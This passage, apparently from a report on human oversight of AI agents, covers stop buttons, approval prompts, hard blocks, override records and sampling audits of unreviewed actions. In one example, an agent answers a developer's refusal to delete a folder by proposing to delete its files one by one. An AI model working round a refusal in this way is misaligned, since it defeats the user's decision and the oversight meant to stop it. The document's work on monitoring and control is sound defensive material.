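Requiring people to give a reason when they correct an AI system is a better starting point than setting a minimum size for corrections. This is an inference from forecasting, where requiring a reason reduced unnecessary adjustments in laboratory experiments and a minimum size discouraged useful ones.

Designers can limit what an agent can reach so that people don't need to judge each action. OpenAI reports that its sandbox made a decision unnecessary for about 93% of actions, though this figure depends on the type of work. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted more than reliability. More than half of their answers about what would make them give agents more freedom called for limits, visible actions or a way to undo actions.

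Hard blocks should cover the few actions that are hard to reverse and almost never legitimate. For example, Claude Code's automated check will never approve sending secrets outside the company, although a user can leave the mode that uses this check or run the command personally. The case for these blocks is partly an inference from Citigroup's mistaken order, and the warning against using them widely comes from the hospital drug trial.

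Nobody should have to give a reason, get a manager's approval or stay within a quota to stop a system. The organisation can ask for an explanation afterwards. This advice rests on the arithmetic above and, by inference, on the delays in the drug trial. None of the studies discussed here compared an unrestricted stop button with a restricted one.

Refusing an action should be as easy as approving it, and users should be able to say how far the refusal goes. For example, an agent might respond to a developer's refusal to delete a folder by proposing to delete the files in it one at a time. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. They also warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only show that the user is tired.

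When the software needs to ask a person for approval, it should describe what the action will do, not just display the command. A request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. The accident reports support this advice, although they don't show how many more dangerous actions people would catch with clearer wording.

### What to record

An organisation should count corrections, refusals and stops separately, since a good record for one can look like a bad record for another. For each, it should record the default, what the person did, the reason and the outcome. It should also record attempts that the software blocked and changes to inputs, which can otherwise be missing from the statistics, as in forecasting and banking.

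Counting the overrides above a minimum size can reveal inflated adjustments. For agents, a similar measure would be the broadest permission each user has granted. If requests for approval fall while broad permissions increase, users are probably avoiding the requests. This is an inference from the forecasting experiment, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's permission settings suggest that it also applies to agents.

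Trębacz and colleagues list what OpenAI monitors during use: how often actions need review, how many the reviewer approves or rejects, how much delay it adds, how often users override it, and which commands it flags most. These figures measure inconvenience well, but none of them measures how many harmful actions went unstopped.

### Checking what nobody touched

To find missed overrides, an organisation has to examine cases where nobody intervened, but a simple random sample of those cases rarely includes the worst errors. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, so a random sample of 100 actions would probably contain one or none.

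An organisation can check every irreversible action and a random sample of the rest. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 80 of them irreversible. Reviewers examine all 80 and find two harmful ones. They also examine 100 of the other 9,920 and find one, which represents about 99 harmful actions among the 9,920. The estimated total is therefore 101 harmful actions, or about 1% of the 10,000. Dividing the three harmful actions found by the 180 checked would give 1.7%, which is too high because irreversible actions are overrepresented among those checked.

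The estimate is still rough. One harmful action in a sample of 100 is consistent with anywhere from about three to 540 in the full set. But the count of irreversible harmful actions, which matter most, is exact if reviewers recognise them.

As in the benefits office's monthly sample, reviewers should judge each action before they learn whether the software approved it, and they need access to the original evidence. Both recommendations are inferences from the evidence on criminal justice and benefit fraud.

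### Trying a restriction before adopting it

An organisation could begin by having the software record which overrides a new rule would block, while still allowing them. It can then check whether those overrides helped or did harm. This takes little effort, but it doesn't show how people would respond once the rule was enforced, and those responses caused much of the harm in Sydney.

An organisation that plans to restrict overrides should introduce the restriction in some teams, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. It should randomise whole teams rather than individuals because colleagues share settings and advice. The main outcome should be total harm, including harm from missed overrides, with severe harm reported separately. If the system is high-risk under EU law, the trial can vary how people override it but should leave them able to do so.

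Severe harm may be too rare to measure by comparing sessions with and without the restriction. Suppose a restriction doubles the rate of serious accidents from one in 10,000 sessions to two. An organisation would need about 235,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Most organisations will have to rely on drills with simulated faults, run with and without the restriction.

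They should also decide in advance which harms would end the trial early, and check for those harms even while the main result is improving. The review board stopped the drug trial while its main result was improving.
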